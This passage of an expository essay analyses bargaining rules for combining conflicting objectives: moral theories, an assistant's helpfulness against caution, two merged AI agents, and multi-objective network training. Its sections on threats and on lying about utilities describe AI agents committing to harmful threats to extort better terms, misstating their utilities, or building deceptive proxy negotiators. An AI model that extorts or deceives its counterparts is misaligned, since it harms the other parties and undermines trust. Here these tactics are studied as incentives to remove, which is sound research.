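If Jenny adds the two theories' scores, she lets two die, because this lowers utilitarianism's score by 1 and raises common-sense morality's by 19. She also funds extinction-risk work, because this lowers common-sense morality's score by 1 and raises utilitarianism's by 19. Deciding each issue separately gives (9, 9), and so does comparing the totals for all four combinations, which are 0, 18, −18 and 0. The two methods agree whenever each theory's score for a combination is the sum of its scores for the separate choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this agreement as an advantage of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

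However, the weights have to stay the same from one decision to the next. If Jenny rescales each theory's scores to the same range separately for each decision, every decision appears to have equal stakes under both theories, so both are ties. With 51 per cent credence in utilitarianism, she would follow it on both issues and end up at (10, −10). This ignores the stakes as completely as the separate Nash bargains do, and it also gives common-sense morality no chance of winning.

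Rescaling once over all four combinations avoids the problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention "broad" versions that rescale over all possible options, not just the available ones. These keep the weights fixed, though a terrible option like Abdullah's rat experiment could still affect the result.

The same difficulty affects the relative utilitarian solution, which adds the bargainers' utilities after rescaling them to a common range. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) derives this solution from axioms that include two about randomising, which together require that choosing at random between actions never leave one strictly better or worse off. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can't be read as the choices of a single agent who obeys the standard axioms for decisions under risk. But a rule that meets these conditions within each problem can still choose badly across several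 problems if it rescales the utilities differently each time.

### Bargaining before the game is known

Armstrong (2010), in *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell*, makes a more general case for fixing the weights in advance. In one example, two players can split some money as €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, or they can choose an option that gives the first player an aircraft carrier and the second nothing. They get nothing if they disagree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is roughly a coin toss between the carrier for the first player and €3 for the second. The Nash solution gives almost the same lottery with these payoffs, although Armstrong claims it does better.

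Now suppose the players have to choose a rule before they learn which of them will have the carrier option. If they plan to use either solution once they know, each has a one-in-four chance of a carrier and gets about a euro on average. Both prefer to agree that whoever has the option takes it, which gives each a one-in-two chance of a carrier.

Armstrong proposes choosing a weight μ once and then maximising U1 + μ·U2 in every game. No other plan can give both players a higher expected utility. A plan that did so would also have a higher expected weighted sum, but Armstrong's plan already achieves the largest possible sum in each game.

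Conversely, any plan that wastes nothing must, apart from ties, match the choices made with one fixed weight. The set of expected utilities that the players could reach is convex, so we can draw a straight line through the plan's result with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weight. If the plan didn't maximise the corresponding weighted sum in some game, improving its choice there would push the result across the line and out of the set.

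The argument also covers a series of independent games. It fails if the first game is for a left shoe and the second for a right shoe, because winning one shoe changes the value of the other. Jenny's two choices are independent, and any weight between 1/19 and 19 on common-sense morality gives (9, 9), so she needs only a rough idea of how the theories compare.

The players must also agree on how likely each game is. Otherwise each would trade influence in games it thinks unlikely for influence in games it expects. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) studies parties with different beliefs, for whom an efficient plan shifts priorities over time. Jenny's theories can both use her forecasts, so this problem matters more for separate agents.

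Armstrong admits that his argument doesn't determine the weight μ. Each player wants the other's utility to count for less, so they have to bargain over the weight, and they could use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Gains from trade*, a later post, similarly says that agents who may meet again in unknown circumstances should agree on a common scale for their utilities and maximise the sum.

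One commenter objected that Armstrong had found nothing wrong with either solution. Once the players know who can have the carrier, giving it away no longer benefits them both, so the commenter asked why a player with nothing to gain should keep a commitment made in ignorance. The objection is somewhat persuasive when the players are people, who may need a reason to cooperate after the facts come out. It is less persuasive when one person or company is choosing between two objectives, because there is no second party who could refuse to cooperate.

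### Myerson's theorem on timing

Welfare economists call judgements made before an uncertainty resolves *ex ante* and those made afterwards *ex post*, terms that Mongin and Pivato (2018) use to distinguish versions of the Pareto principle. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asks which rules can be used at either time. His rules choose a point from any feasible set that is convex and comprehensive, meaning that the parties can always throw utility away. He proves two theorems:

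1. A rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and a linearity condition must be utilitarian, which means that it maximises a weighted sum.
2. A rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and a concavity condition must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

Suppose a coin toss will determine which of two feasible sets the company faces. The company can wait and apply its rule to the set that comes up, or apply the rule now to all the plans that specify what to do in each case. Linearity requires both procedures to give the same expected utilities. Concavity requires only that planning ahead gives neither side a lower expected utility than waiting.

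The Nash solution satisfies Pareto optimality and independence, so it must fail concavity. For example, suppose there is an even chance that next month's requests will all be harmless, so the assistant can score 10 on helpfulness and has almost nothing to gain in caution. Otherwise, the company faces its usual frontier, where u1 + 2·u2 = 10. If the company waits to see which kind of month it is, the Nash solution is (5, 2.5) in an ordinary month and about (10, 0) in a harmless one, for an average of (7.5, 1.25). If it plans ahead with the disagreement point d still at (0, 0), the solution is (5, 2.5) on average, which the company can reach only by refusing every doubtful request in an ordinary month. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives (7.5, 1.25) if the company waits, but about (6.67, 1.67) if it plans ahead.

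Planning ahead therefore reduces helpfulness under both rules. Unlike in Jenny's case, separate bargains waste nothing here, since these averages all lie on the frontier. A bargain over everything can avoid waste, but it can also just shift the compromise toward one objective.

Myerson doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right rule. Someone who always bargains at the same stage, say before learning which case has come up, can keep the Nash solution without the two procedures conflicting. His second theorem also allows the egalitarian solution for people who accept that planning ahead may help both sides but won't hurt either, though the choice of timing still matters for them. Prettenthaler, in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, points out that giving priority to the worst off is ambiguous when a government can allocate aid both before and after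 an earthquake.

The theorems don't supply the weights either. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that without a common scale, even a plain sum isn't well defined. So getting a rule that doesn't depend on timing means giving up scale invariance.

### Which decisions belong together

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the largest possible bargain is the most fundamental, but they object that nobody can carry it out and that any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled grouping, which they call decisionism. At any moment, your options are the plans you can decide on then. Nobody can settle on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together. She should therefore let two die and fund extinction-risk work. If she treated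 the choices separately, the Moral Marketplace Theory could permit any of the four combinations.

Decisionism gives the right answer for Jenny, but that answer depends on what she knows when she decides. If she hears about the donation only after deciding about the killing, she couldn't have decided on both together, so decisionism leaves her with two separate bargains, although her credences and the stakes are the same. The boundary between one bargain and two is also vague, since Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

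Plant instead lets the theories trade over time, so each theory's share of your resources includes future money and time. Suppose you have 60 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible and 40 per cent that it is seriously wrong. The first theory could claim the meat. But it has little at stake and may benefit from the other theory's cooperation later, so it accepts a salad in return for something such as more charity work.

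Plant also considers a student torn between AI safety and global poverty who has to choose a career and where to donate. Separate bargains would split both the career and the donations, but someone who splits a career is unlikely to succeed in either field. A joint bargain could assign the whole career to one cause and give more of the donations to the other. Plant grants that larger bargains are complicated, but replies that planning a life is hard even for someone with no moral doubts.

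That is a fair answer to the objection that grand bargains are impractical, but a weaker one to the objection that small bargains give different results. Someone who gives the two objectives fixed weights can make independent decisions one at a time and still reach the best overall plan, whereas someone who applies the Nash solution to each decision separately may end up far from the overall bargain, as Jenny does. Better forecasts or more careful arithmetic within each decision won't fix this.

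### What a grand bargain costs

A bargain over many decisions requires a forecast of them, and that forecast can change today's decision. In the earlier assistant example, suppose the company plans ahead for a mixture of ordinary and harmless cases. If it expects no harmless cases, the Nash solution for the ordinary ones is (5, 2.5). If it expects a quarter of cases to be harmless, the solution for the ordinary ones becomes (3.33, 3.33). If it expects half, the solution becomes (0, 5), which means refusing every doubtful request.

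Under a single bargain over all requests, adding harmless requests, such as those for cake recipes, can make the assistant stricter with doubtful ones. The harmless requests raise helpfulness without any loss on the other objective, so the bargain gives up more helpfulness elsewhere. That might be fair between two departments that each have a claim to a share of the benefits, but it looks like a mistake for a company that cares about what its refusals achieve. With fixed weights on the two objectives, the number of harmless requests would not affect how the assistant treats doubtful ones.

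A grand bargain also binds later choices. Under the agreement, Jenny gives up the option utilitarianism favours in the choice about killing, in return for the donation it favours. If she lets two die and then reopens the question of the donation as a separate bargain, a coin toss decides it. The expected result is (−0.5, 9.5) instead of (9, 9), and the concession on killing has gained nothing for utilitarianism. Jenny therefore has to remember the deal and keep it, perhaps after her credences have changed. With fixed weights, she needs no such commitment. She would fund extinction-risk work whatever she had decided about the killing, because 19 points outweigh 1.

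### An assistant with many small decisions

An AI assistant may answer millions of requests, so small losses from separate bargains would add up. Suppose half of the requests concern household chemicals, with the company's usual frontier, u1 + 2·u2 = 10. The other half concern dangerous pathogens, where refusals prevent more harm and sacrifice less helpfulness, so the frontier is 2·u1 + u2 = 10. With d at (0, 0), separate Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky bargains give (5, 2.5) for the chemicals and (2.5, 5) for the pathogens, an average of (3.75, 3.75). Separate egalitarian bargains give (3.33, 3.33) for each half. A single bargain over all the requests gives an average of (5, 5) under all three rules, by answering every question about chemicals and refusing every one about pathogens.

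Decisionism helps here if it applies to the company, which can decide on one policy for all requests. An assistant that sees one conversation at a time can decide only how to reply to that one, so applying decisionism to it would lead back to separate bargains. To make Plant's trades over time, the assistant would have to keep a record of past concessions across conversations and predict which requests are still to come.

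Armstrong's approach suits this situation better. The company can bargain once, over the mix of requests it expects, and then give the assistant a fixed exchange rate to apply to each request. In this example, any rate between half a point and two points of helpfulness per point of caution leads to (5, 5). The assistant doesn't have to remember earlier requests or predict later ones.

The method needs a further instruction where the frontier is straight. If all requests were about household chemicals, the Nash solution would imply a rate of two to one, and every policy on the frontier would tie at that rate. The company would have to set the balance directly, for instance by telling the assistant what share of doubtful requests to refuse. It would also have to revisit the rate if the mix of requests changed a lot. Frequent changes would bring back some of the waste, because an assistant that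 used one rate in January and another in February would miss compromises that could have raised both scores over the two months.

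## Merging the utility functions of two AI agents

A proposal for AI agents with conflicting goals also uses fixed weights. On SL4, a mailing list about future technology, Wei Dai and Tim Freeman suggested that instead of fighting, two such agents could build a third agent together and give it all their resources. The third agent would pursue some mixture of their goals.

Merging is mainly a way for two agents to enforce a deal. Once their joint successor controls all their resources, neither agent has the means to back out. The agents must still be able to inspect the successor's design and hand over their resources at the same time. They must also solve a bargaining problem to choose the successor's utility function.

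Unlike helpfulness and caution, two agents or their owners can refuse to agree. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch considers two nations that might share one powerful AI system, and a couple who share a domestic robot. If the nations can't agree on how the system should balance their interests, each may build its own, and an arms race would leave both with less time to make their systems safe.

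### Why the successor would maximise a weighted sum

Suppose agent 1 cares only about the assistant's helpfulness score, agent 2 cares only about its caution score, and the disagreement point d is (0, 0). Suppose also that they build a successor that maximises the product of their expected gains, as the Nash solution does. The policies at (10, 0) and (0, 5) both have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them has expected scores of (5, 2.5) and a product of 12.5. The successor would therefore prefer the coin toss to either policy, which is impossible for an agent that values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes.

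They could instead have the successor multiply the two scores for each outcome and then average the products. The coin toss would then be worth 0, so the successor would choose a policy that scored (1, 1) for certain, even though both of its makers would prefer the coin toss.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum avoids both faults. His theorem assumes that the makers and the successor all maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs. It also assumes that the successor prefers whatever both makers prefer, and is indifferent when both of them are.

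1. If two options give both makers the same utilities, the successor must be indifferent between them. The successor's utility, W, therefore depends only on u1 and u2.

2. Everyone values a coin toss at the average of its two results. So at the midpoint between two pairs of utilities, W must be halfway between its values at the ends. The same holds for other odds.

3. A function that changes evenly along every straight line has the form W = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + c, where c is a constant.

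4. If w1 were negative, a change that helped agent 1 a lot and agent 2 very slightly would lower W, although both makers wanted it. So neither weight is negative.

Critch gets the same formula without assuming that the successor has a utility function. He assumes only that it can choose a policy at random before it starts, and that no other policy would be better for both makers. By the same argument as for Armstrong's players, the policy must then maximise a weighted sum for some pair of weights.

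The agents therefore don't have to merge physically. If two agents with the same beliefs coordinate so well that neither could do better without the other doing worse, they already behave, apart from ties, like one agent maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. But neither result determines the weights. A successor that served agent 1 and ignored agent 2 would satisfy Critch's condition with a weight of zero on agent 2, and he points out that two nations would be unlikely to agree to that.

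### Getting the weights from a bargain

A bargaining solution can supply the weights. For the Nash solution, each agent's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain at the Nash point, because that point maximizes the sum of the gains when each is divided by its value there. In the assistant example, the gains are 5 and 2.5, so the weights are 1/5 and 1/2.5, or 1:2, which matches the exchange rate found earlier. If agent 2's utilities were all doubled, its gain would double and its weight would halve, so the successor would behave as before.

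For the other two rules, the weights have to be calculated from the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. In the budget problem, where the utilities are x and √(1 − x), the ratio of the weights is 1:2√(1 − x). The Nash solution gives 1:1.15, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both give 1:1.24. A successor with either pair of weights would divide the money as the agents had agreed.

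A successor will face choices that nobody listed when the agents bargained, and it can apply the same weights to those. For the decisions the agents had in mind, the weights add nothing, because they only describe an outcome that the agents have already chosen in some other way.

### When the weights leave a tie

With weights of 1:2, every policy on the assistant's straight frontier has the same weighted sum, so the successor would be indifferent between answering everything and refusing every doubtful request. The weights also leave out the disagreement point. If agent 1 could get 4 without a deal, the Nash solution would be (7, 1.5), with gains of 3 and 1.5, and the weights would again be 1:2. A successor with those weights might choose (0, 5), which is worse for agent 1 than no deal. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems with his approach.

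The agents could add an instruction for ties, such as choosing the policy closest to (5, 2.5), but this works only if the tie is exact. Suppose they had misjudged the frontier by one per cent, and it was really u1 + 2.02·u2 = 10. The strictest policy would then score (0, 4.95), for a weighted total (u1 + 2·u2) of 9.9, while the most permissive one would still total 10. The successor would therefore answer every request.

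Another repair is to bargain over a lottery between weights. Before switching the successor on, the agents could toss a coin to decide between weights of 1:1.9 and 1:2.1. With 1:1.9 the successor chooses (10, 0), and with 1:2.1 it chooses (0, 5), so the expected scores are (5, 2.5). A small error in the frontier hardly matters, since the chosen result scores clearly higher than the other under either pair of weights. However, the agents have to give up their resources before the coin lands, or the loser will have reason to withdraw. The assistant's users also get one extreme or the other, which they may like less than the two agents do.

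Critch suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved. For example, the successor could maximise

u1 + 2·u2 − 0.01 × (u1 − 5)²

On the expected frontier this selects (5, 2.5), and with the one per cent error it selects about (5.5, 2.2). The drawback is that it departs slightly from Harsanyi's conditions, because the successor will now turn down a few gambles that both makers would accept.

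### When the agents expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs, but agents with different training may well make different forecasts. Critch proved that a fixed weighted sum is then no longer good enough. After each observation, a policy that wastes nothing must maximise

w1 × P1 × E1(u1) + w2 × P2 × E2(u2)

P1 is the probability that agent 1 had assigned to what the successor has observed so far, given the successor's actions, and E1 is the expected value under agent 1's beliefs. P2 and E2 are defined the same way for agent 2. If the weights start equal, and agent 1 had given an event a probability of 0.9 while agent 2 had given it 0.1, the ratio of the weights becomes 9:1 when the event happens. If the agents have the same beliefs, P1 and P2 are always equal, so the ratio never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

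To prove this, Critch imagines a coin that lands on agent 1's side with probability w1. If it does, agent 1's beliefs about the world are true and only agent 1's utility counts. Otherwise, the same holds for agent 2. Before any observations, a policy's expected utility in this setup is the weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities. So the best policy for the pair is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. After each observation, that agent would update the odds by Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight on each side by the probability that side's beliefs gave to the observation.

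His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot can't achieve this for both of them with fixed weights, but it can if the weights shift to 9:1 in Alice's favour when the cake looks red and in Bob's when it looks green. When the cake looks red, giving it all to Alice then has a weighted utility of 27, compared with 20 for an even split.

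Milder disagreements can leave the decision unchanged. If Alice and Bob were only 60 per cent sure, the weights would shift to 3:2 and the robot would still cut the cake in half, because 0.6 × 30 is only 18. But the shifts accumulate. After three independent observations like the one in the example, all as Alice predicted, the ratio would be 729:1, and the robot would in practice work for Alice alone.

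Critch compares the arrangement to a bet that the machine settles. Its weakness is that, as in a bet, the two sides can't both be right. The policy is efficient only according to Alice's and Bob's own beliefs about the cake, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each of them gets 15 on average, which is less than the 20 from an even split. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own accordingly. If Bob simply knows something about the sensors that Alice doesn't, they would do better to trade the information than to bet on it.

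### Threats

Two agents that might fight can also influence the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cover threats. In his model, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The result of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point d, which then determines the Nash solution. Each side picks its threat for its effect on the final agreement, even if carrying it out would harm that side too.

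Suppose agent 1 can share its data or withhold them, and agent 2 can help agent 1 or obstruct it. The payoffs are in money, which the agents can transfer and which both value in proportion to its amount:

| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares | (6, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Agent 1 withholds | (5, 0) | (1, 0) |

One candidate for the disagreement point d is the pair of security levels, the most that each agent can guarantee itself. Agent 1 can be sure of 2 by sharing, and agent 2 can't be sure of more than 0. The highest total is 10, which is 8 more than the total at (2, 0). When money is transferable, all three bargaining rules split this surplus equally, which gives (6, 4). But (2, 0) isn't a possible outcome of the game, because agent 2 gets 0 only if agent 1 withholds, and then agent 1 can't be sure of 2.

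In Nash's model, d has to result from an actual pair of threats. If the threats would lead to payoffs of t1 and t2, an equal split of the surplus gives agent 1

t1 + (10 − t1 − t2)/2 = 5 + (t1 − t2)/2

Agent 1 therefore wants to maximize t1 − t2, and agent 2 wants to minimize it. In the top row of the table the difference is 2 or −1, and in the bottom row it is 5 or 1. Agent 1 can ensure a difference of at least 1 by threatening to withhold, and agent 2 can keep it from exceeding 1 by threatening to obstruct. These threats lead to (1, 0), and splitting the remaining 9 equally gives (5.5, 4.5).

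In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) call this pair the coco value, short for cooperative–competitive. They split any game into a part in which both players get the average of the two payoffs and a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value adds the best result of the cooperative part, here 5 each, to the value of the competitive part, here 0.5 for agent 1 and −0.5 for agent 2. Kalai and Kalai point out that the earlier solutions of Nash, Raiffa and others for games with threats all give this answer when the players can pay each other.

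Their example is two hot-dog sellers, who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Under the coco value, the second seller goes to the airport and the first pays $160 in compensation, so they end up with $440 and $240. This result depends on each seller's threat to go to the beach, which both would carry out anyway because each earns more there whatever the other does.

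In the game between the two agents, no matter what agent 2 does, agent 1 does better by sharing. When agent 1 shares, agent 2 does better by helping. Without threats, they would therefore arrive at (6, 4), which already has the highest total. Agent 1 gives up half a unit only because agent 2 can threaten to obstruct it.

Such threats are effective only if the agents can commit to carrying them out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's reasoning to repeated games with contracts, in which enforcing a threat is much less of a problem. They consider his solution better justified in that setting. AI agents might also be able to commit themselves through code that others can read. That would make it easier to merge, but also easier to extort better terms.

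### Taking away the reward for threats

Suppose agent 2 acquires a device that can destroy 4 units of agent 1's utility without losing any of its own. Agent 2's best threat then lowers t1 by another 4, and the coco value moves from (5.5, 4.5) to (3.5, 6.5), even though nobody uses the device. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives the general rule that, with two players, the ability to do $1,000 of harm at no cost is worth $500. AI agents that expected to settle their conflicts by the coco value would have a reason to invent ways of hurting each other.

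Diffractor blames the coco value's axiom that a player never loses by gaining a strategy. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom by arguing that an arbiter should not punish players for revealing more options. Their argument is reasonable for options that create something, but the axiom also covers weapons. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can't swerve, so a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time.

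Diffractor's first alternative is to let each agent fall back only on behaviour that would be in its own interest if bargaining failed. In the game above this means sharing and helping, so d is (6, 4) and agent 1 pays nothing. But many games have several such fallbacks, and the agents would have to bargain over which one to use. One commenter defended the coco value, arguing that an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may do best to commit to a self-damaging threat that it never expects to carry out, so we can't dismiss the threat as a bluff. The same commenter suggested basing d on what happens when bargaining does fail. That would keep the theory realistic, but the agents will have little evidence about such failures if they nearly always agree.

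In 2022 Diffractor went on to propose the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two agents that can pay each other, it works like this:

1. Choose at random which agent moves first.
2. The first mover commits to an action. It then pays the other agent just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff, instead of the reply that the other agent would prefer.
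3. If some other pair of actions has a higher total still, they switch to it, and the second mover keeps the extra.
4. Each agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

In the example, if agent 1 moves first, it shares. Agent 2's favourite reply is to help, which is worth 4 to it, so agent 1 gets the remaining 6. If agent 2 moves first, it helps, and agent 1's favourite reply is worth 6, which leaves 4 for agent 2. The ROSE value is therefore (6, 4). The destructive device doesn't let agent 2 extract any more, because using it lowers the total and the payoff from agent 1's favourite reply by the same amount.

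The ROSE value still rewards some threats. If one agent can harm another only when the other doesn't do what it wants, it can still gain by threatening that harm, but its reward is proportional to what it would gain by carrying out the threat, not to the harm. According to Diffractor, an agent that could make itself $10 better off while costing its victim $100 would get about $10 for holding back. Without transferable money, a game can have several ROSE outcomes. Diffractor's simplest proof that no other rule would work covers only the case in which one agent acts and the other can only pay.

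A more basic objection is that neither the coco value nor the ROSE value takes account of what each side was entitled to beforehand. Suppose a baker has made a loaf that is worth $4 to a customer and nothing to himself, and he can either hand it over or throw it away. The coco value gives him $2. The ROSE value gives him nothing, or a cent to break the tie, because he loses nothing by handing it over. To be paid more, he would have to agree a price before buying the flour. Refusing to sell the loaf has the same payoffs as threatening to destroy $4 of the customer's property, so a rule would need information about entitlements to reward the baker and not the extortionist.

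### When the agents favour different rules

Two agents may both want to be fair and still disagree about the rule. Suppose agent 1 considers the Nash solution, (5, 2.5), fair, while agent 2 considers the egalitarian solution, (3.33, 3.33), fair and makes it a final offer. If agent 1 always accepts such offers, other agents will learn to claim whichever theory of fairness benefits them, but if it always refuses, both get nothing.

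As a compromise, agent 1 can accept with a probability just below three-quarters. Agent 2 then expects slightly less than 0.75 × 3.33 = 2.5, the amount that agent 1 considered fair, so it gains nothing by asking for more. If both agents follow this policy, agent 1 limits agent 2 to 2.5, agent 2 limits agent 1 to 3.33, and they can settle just short of (3.33, 2.5). This wastes about a sixth of the weighted total, but neither agent would have gained by adopting a more selfish standard. If agent 2 had thought that agent 1 deserved only 2, the result would have been about (2, 2.5), with no benefit to agent 2.

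### Lying about utilities

All these calculations require each agent to know the other's utilities, and each agent has reasons to misstate its own. Crawford and Varian showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) that an agent can gain under the Nash solution by hiding its diminishing returns. In the budget problem, agent 2 can raise its share from 33 per cent to half by claiming that its utility is 1 − x. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, the same lie raises agent 2's share from 38 per cent to half.

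Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an agent can also gain by exaggerating its best case. If no policy scores above 2.5 on caution, agent 2 can move the outcome from (6.67, 1.67) to (5, 2.5) by persuading agent 1 that a caution score of 5 is possible. A policy that scores (5, 2.5) exists, so the agents can carry out the agreement without exposing the lie.

Under the egalitarian solution, an agent gains by understating its benefit. Agent 2 can move the outcome from (3.33, 3.33) to (2, 4) by reporting half of its true caution scores. Under a weighted sum with weights fixed in advance, an agent would instead exaggerate its scores. Critch adds that agents could misreport their beliefs, or could overstate what they would get without a deal, which helps under any rule that uses d.

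When both agents lie about their utilities, the results may be less bad than expected. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied a class of rules, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, for two agents who divide several goods and can each report any utility function with no increasing returns. It found that one possible equilibrium is roughly the division the agents would reach by trading at market prices if they had equal incomes and followed their true preferences. So the choice between these two rules may matter less when agents can lie freely than it seems to when they are honest.

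In a merger, however, hiding diminishing returns can backfire. Suppose agent 2 claims a utility of 1 − x in the budget problem. The claimed frontier is then a straight line, the implied weights are equal, and every division of the money gives the same weighted sum. If the agents break ties by a lottery over weights, the successor will spend the whole budget on one of them, with equal chances. Agent 2's true expected utility is then 0.5, compared with 0.58 if it had been honest, and agent 1's falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Agent 2 gains from the lie only if the agents have agreed to divide the money between them rather than use a lottery.

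Removing the incentive to lie altogether means giving something up. Roughly speaking, the only rules under which an agent never gains by lying are those that give a randomly chosen agent its favourite outcome, those that choose between two fixed outcomes, and lotteries over such rules. In the budget problem, picking an agent at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which is worse for both than the Nash solution with honest reports.

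Agents can make their agreement depend on facts that will come to light later. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, extend the coco value to players with private information, provided that everyone can observe the truth after the game. This condition allows for private forecasts of the weather or the market, but not for a player's enjoyment of a work of art. An agent's utility function is similarly hard for others to observe, unless they can read its code.

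Even that might not be enough, because an agent or its developer could build a new agent specifically to bargain. Agent 2 could create a negotiator whose utility really is 1 − x. Inspecting the negotiator's code would confirm everything it said, but under the Nash solution it would get half of the budget, where its maker would have got a third. To prevent this, agent 1 would have to bargain as if the negotiator had its maker's utility function, which would require inspecting the negotiator's history as well as its code. Agents could do this if they could read each other's full records, including those of their predecessors. They would still have to decide how far back to look, because the same rule would make an agent whose goals had changed for innocent reasons bargain for goals it no longer had.

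## Training an AI system on two conflicting objectives

A neural network trained on two objectives needs a single quantity to maximise, as does the successor of two merged agents. Training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that raise this quantity. Each of the three bargaining rules defines a different quantity to maximise.

### Three training targets

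If u1 and u2 are the network's average scores and (b1, b2) is the ideal point, the targets to maximise are:

Nash: log(u1 − d1) + log(u2 − d2)

Kalai–Smorodinsky: the smaller of (u1 − d1) / (b1 − d1) and (u2 − d2) / (b2 − d2)

Egalitarian: the smaller of u1 − d1 and u2 − d2

Training on the Nash target is like training on a weighted sum whose weights change as the network improves, because each objective's weight is 1 divided by its current gain. In the assistant example, with d at (0, 0), a network that scores (4, 1) has weights of 1/4 and 1, so a point of caution counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness. At (5, 2.5) it counts twice as much, which matches the rate of exchange between the two on the frontier, so training stops there.

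The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian targets put all the weight on whichever objective is behind. At (4, 1), both put it on caution. The weight jumps to helpfulness as soon as helpfulness falls behind, so Garrido-Merchán lists the egalitarian target as non-smooth. He also says the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not scale invariant, which contradicts his own definition.

The company has to prepare differently for each target before training starts. The Nash target is undefined when either gain is zero or negative, so the company can't use it unmodified if d is the untrained network's scores, because both gains then start at zero. The Kalai–Smorodinsky target requires the best achievable score on each objective, which usually means training one network for helpfulness alone and another for caution alone. The egalitarian target requires a common unit for measuring gains in helpfulness and caution.

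### When one network can't reach the compromise

The theorems about the three rules assume a convex feasible set, which lotteries over outcomes guarantee, but the scores that single networks can reach need not form a convex set. Averaging the parameters of a helpful network and a cautious one may produce a network that is worse than either.

Suppose the company can train networks that score (10, 0), (8, 1), (2, 4) and (0, 5), but the best network between the middle two scores only (4, 1.8). Without lotteries, the rules give these answers:

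- Nash: a tie between (8, 1) and (2, 4), which both have a product of 8.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: (4, 1.8), where the smaller fraction is 36 per cent.
- Egalitarian: (2, 4), where the smaller gain is 2.

The proof that the Nash solution is unique relied on the point halfway between two tied outcomes, but no single network reaches that point here. A tiny measurement error could therefore switch the selection from a very permissive assistant to a very strict one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution no longer gives the two sides equal fractions of their largest possible gains, nor does it give each side half. No weighted sum of the two objectives would select (4, 1.8), as with the compromises that Newberry and Ord describe.

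Tossing a coin between the networks at (8, 1) and (2, 4) gives an average of (5, 2.5), which beats (4, 1.8) on both scores. Lotteries therefore restore the original Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and, with other odds, the egalitarian solution of (3.33, 3.33). The company could toss the coin for each request, or train one network to switch between two styles on a random signal. As before, this assumes that the company judges caution by the average reply, not the worst, and accepts different replies to the same question.

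Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, identify a class of models for which lotteries are unnecessary. They assume that each objective's loss, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, is a convex function of the parameters. Averaging the parameters of two models then gives a model whose loss on each objective is no higher than the average of their losses, so it does at least as well on both objectives as an even lottery between them. The set of attainable losses may still not be convex, but adding lotteries creates no new points on the Pareto frontier.

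Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. The argument also works for averaging predictions instead of parameters, if the result is still an available model. A company can average two forecasts of someone's income, but not two replies to a user. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition, and Han and colleagues leave models with more parameters than the data can determine as an open problem.

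### A bargain over each update

One way around the problem is to bargain over a single small step of training instead of the finished network. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, introduced a method of this kind called Nash-MTL, where MTL stands for multi-task learning. It repeats four steps:

1. For each objective i, compute the gradient gi, which is the direction in which changing the parameters improves that objective fastest. Its length is the rate of improvement.

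2. Treat the objectives as bargainers over an update Δ, a small change to the parameters with a fixed maximum length. Objective i's gain is gi · Δ, the improvement it would get if its rate of improvement stayed constant. If the objectives don't agree, the parameters stay as they are, so every disagreement utility is zero.

3. Find the Nash solution. It has the form Δ = α1·g1 + α2·g2, apart from its length, where the positive weights satisfy

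GᵀGα = 1/α

The columns of G are the gradients, and 1/α contains the reciprocal of each weight. Each objective's weight is 1 divided by its gain.

4. Move the parameters in the direction of Δ, then compute new gradients.

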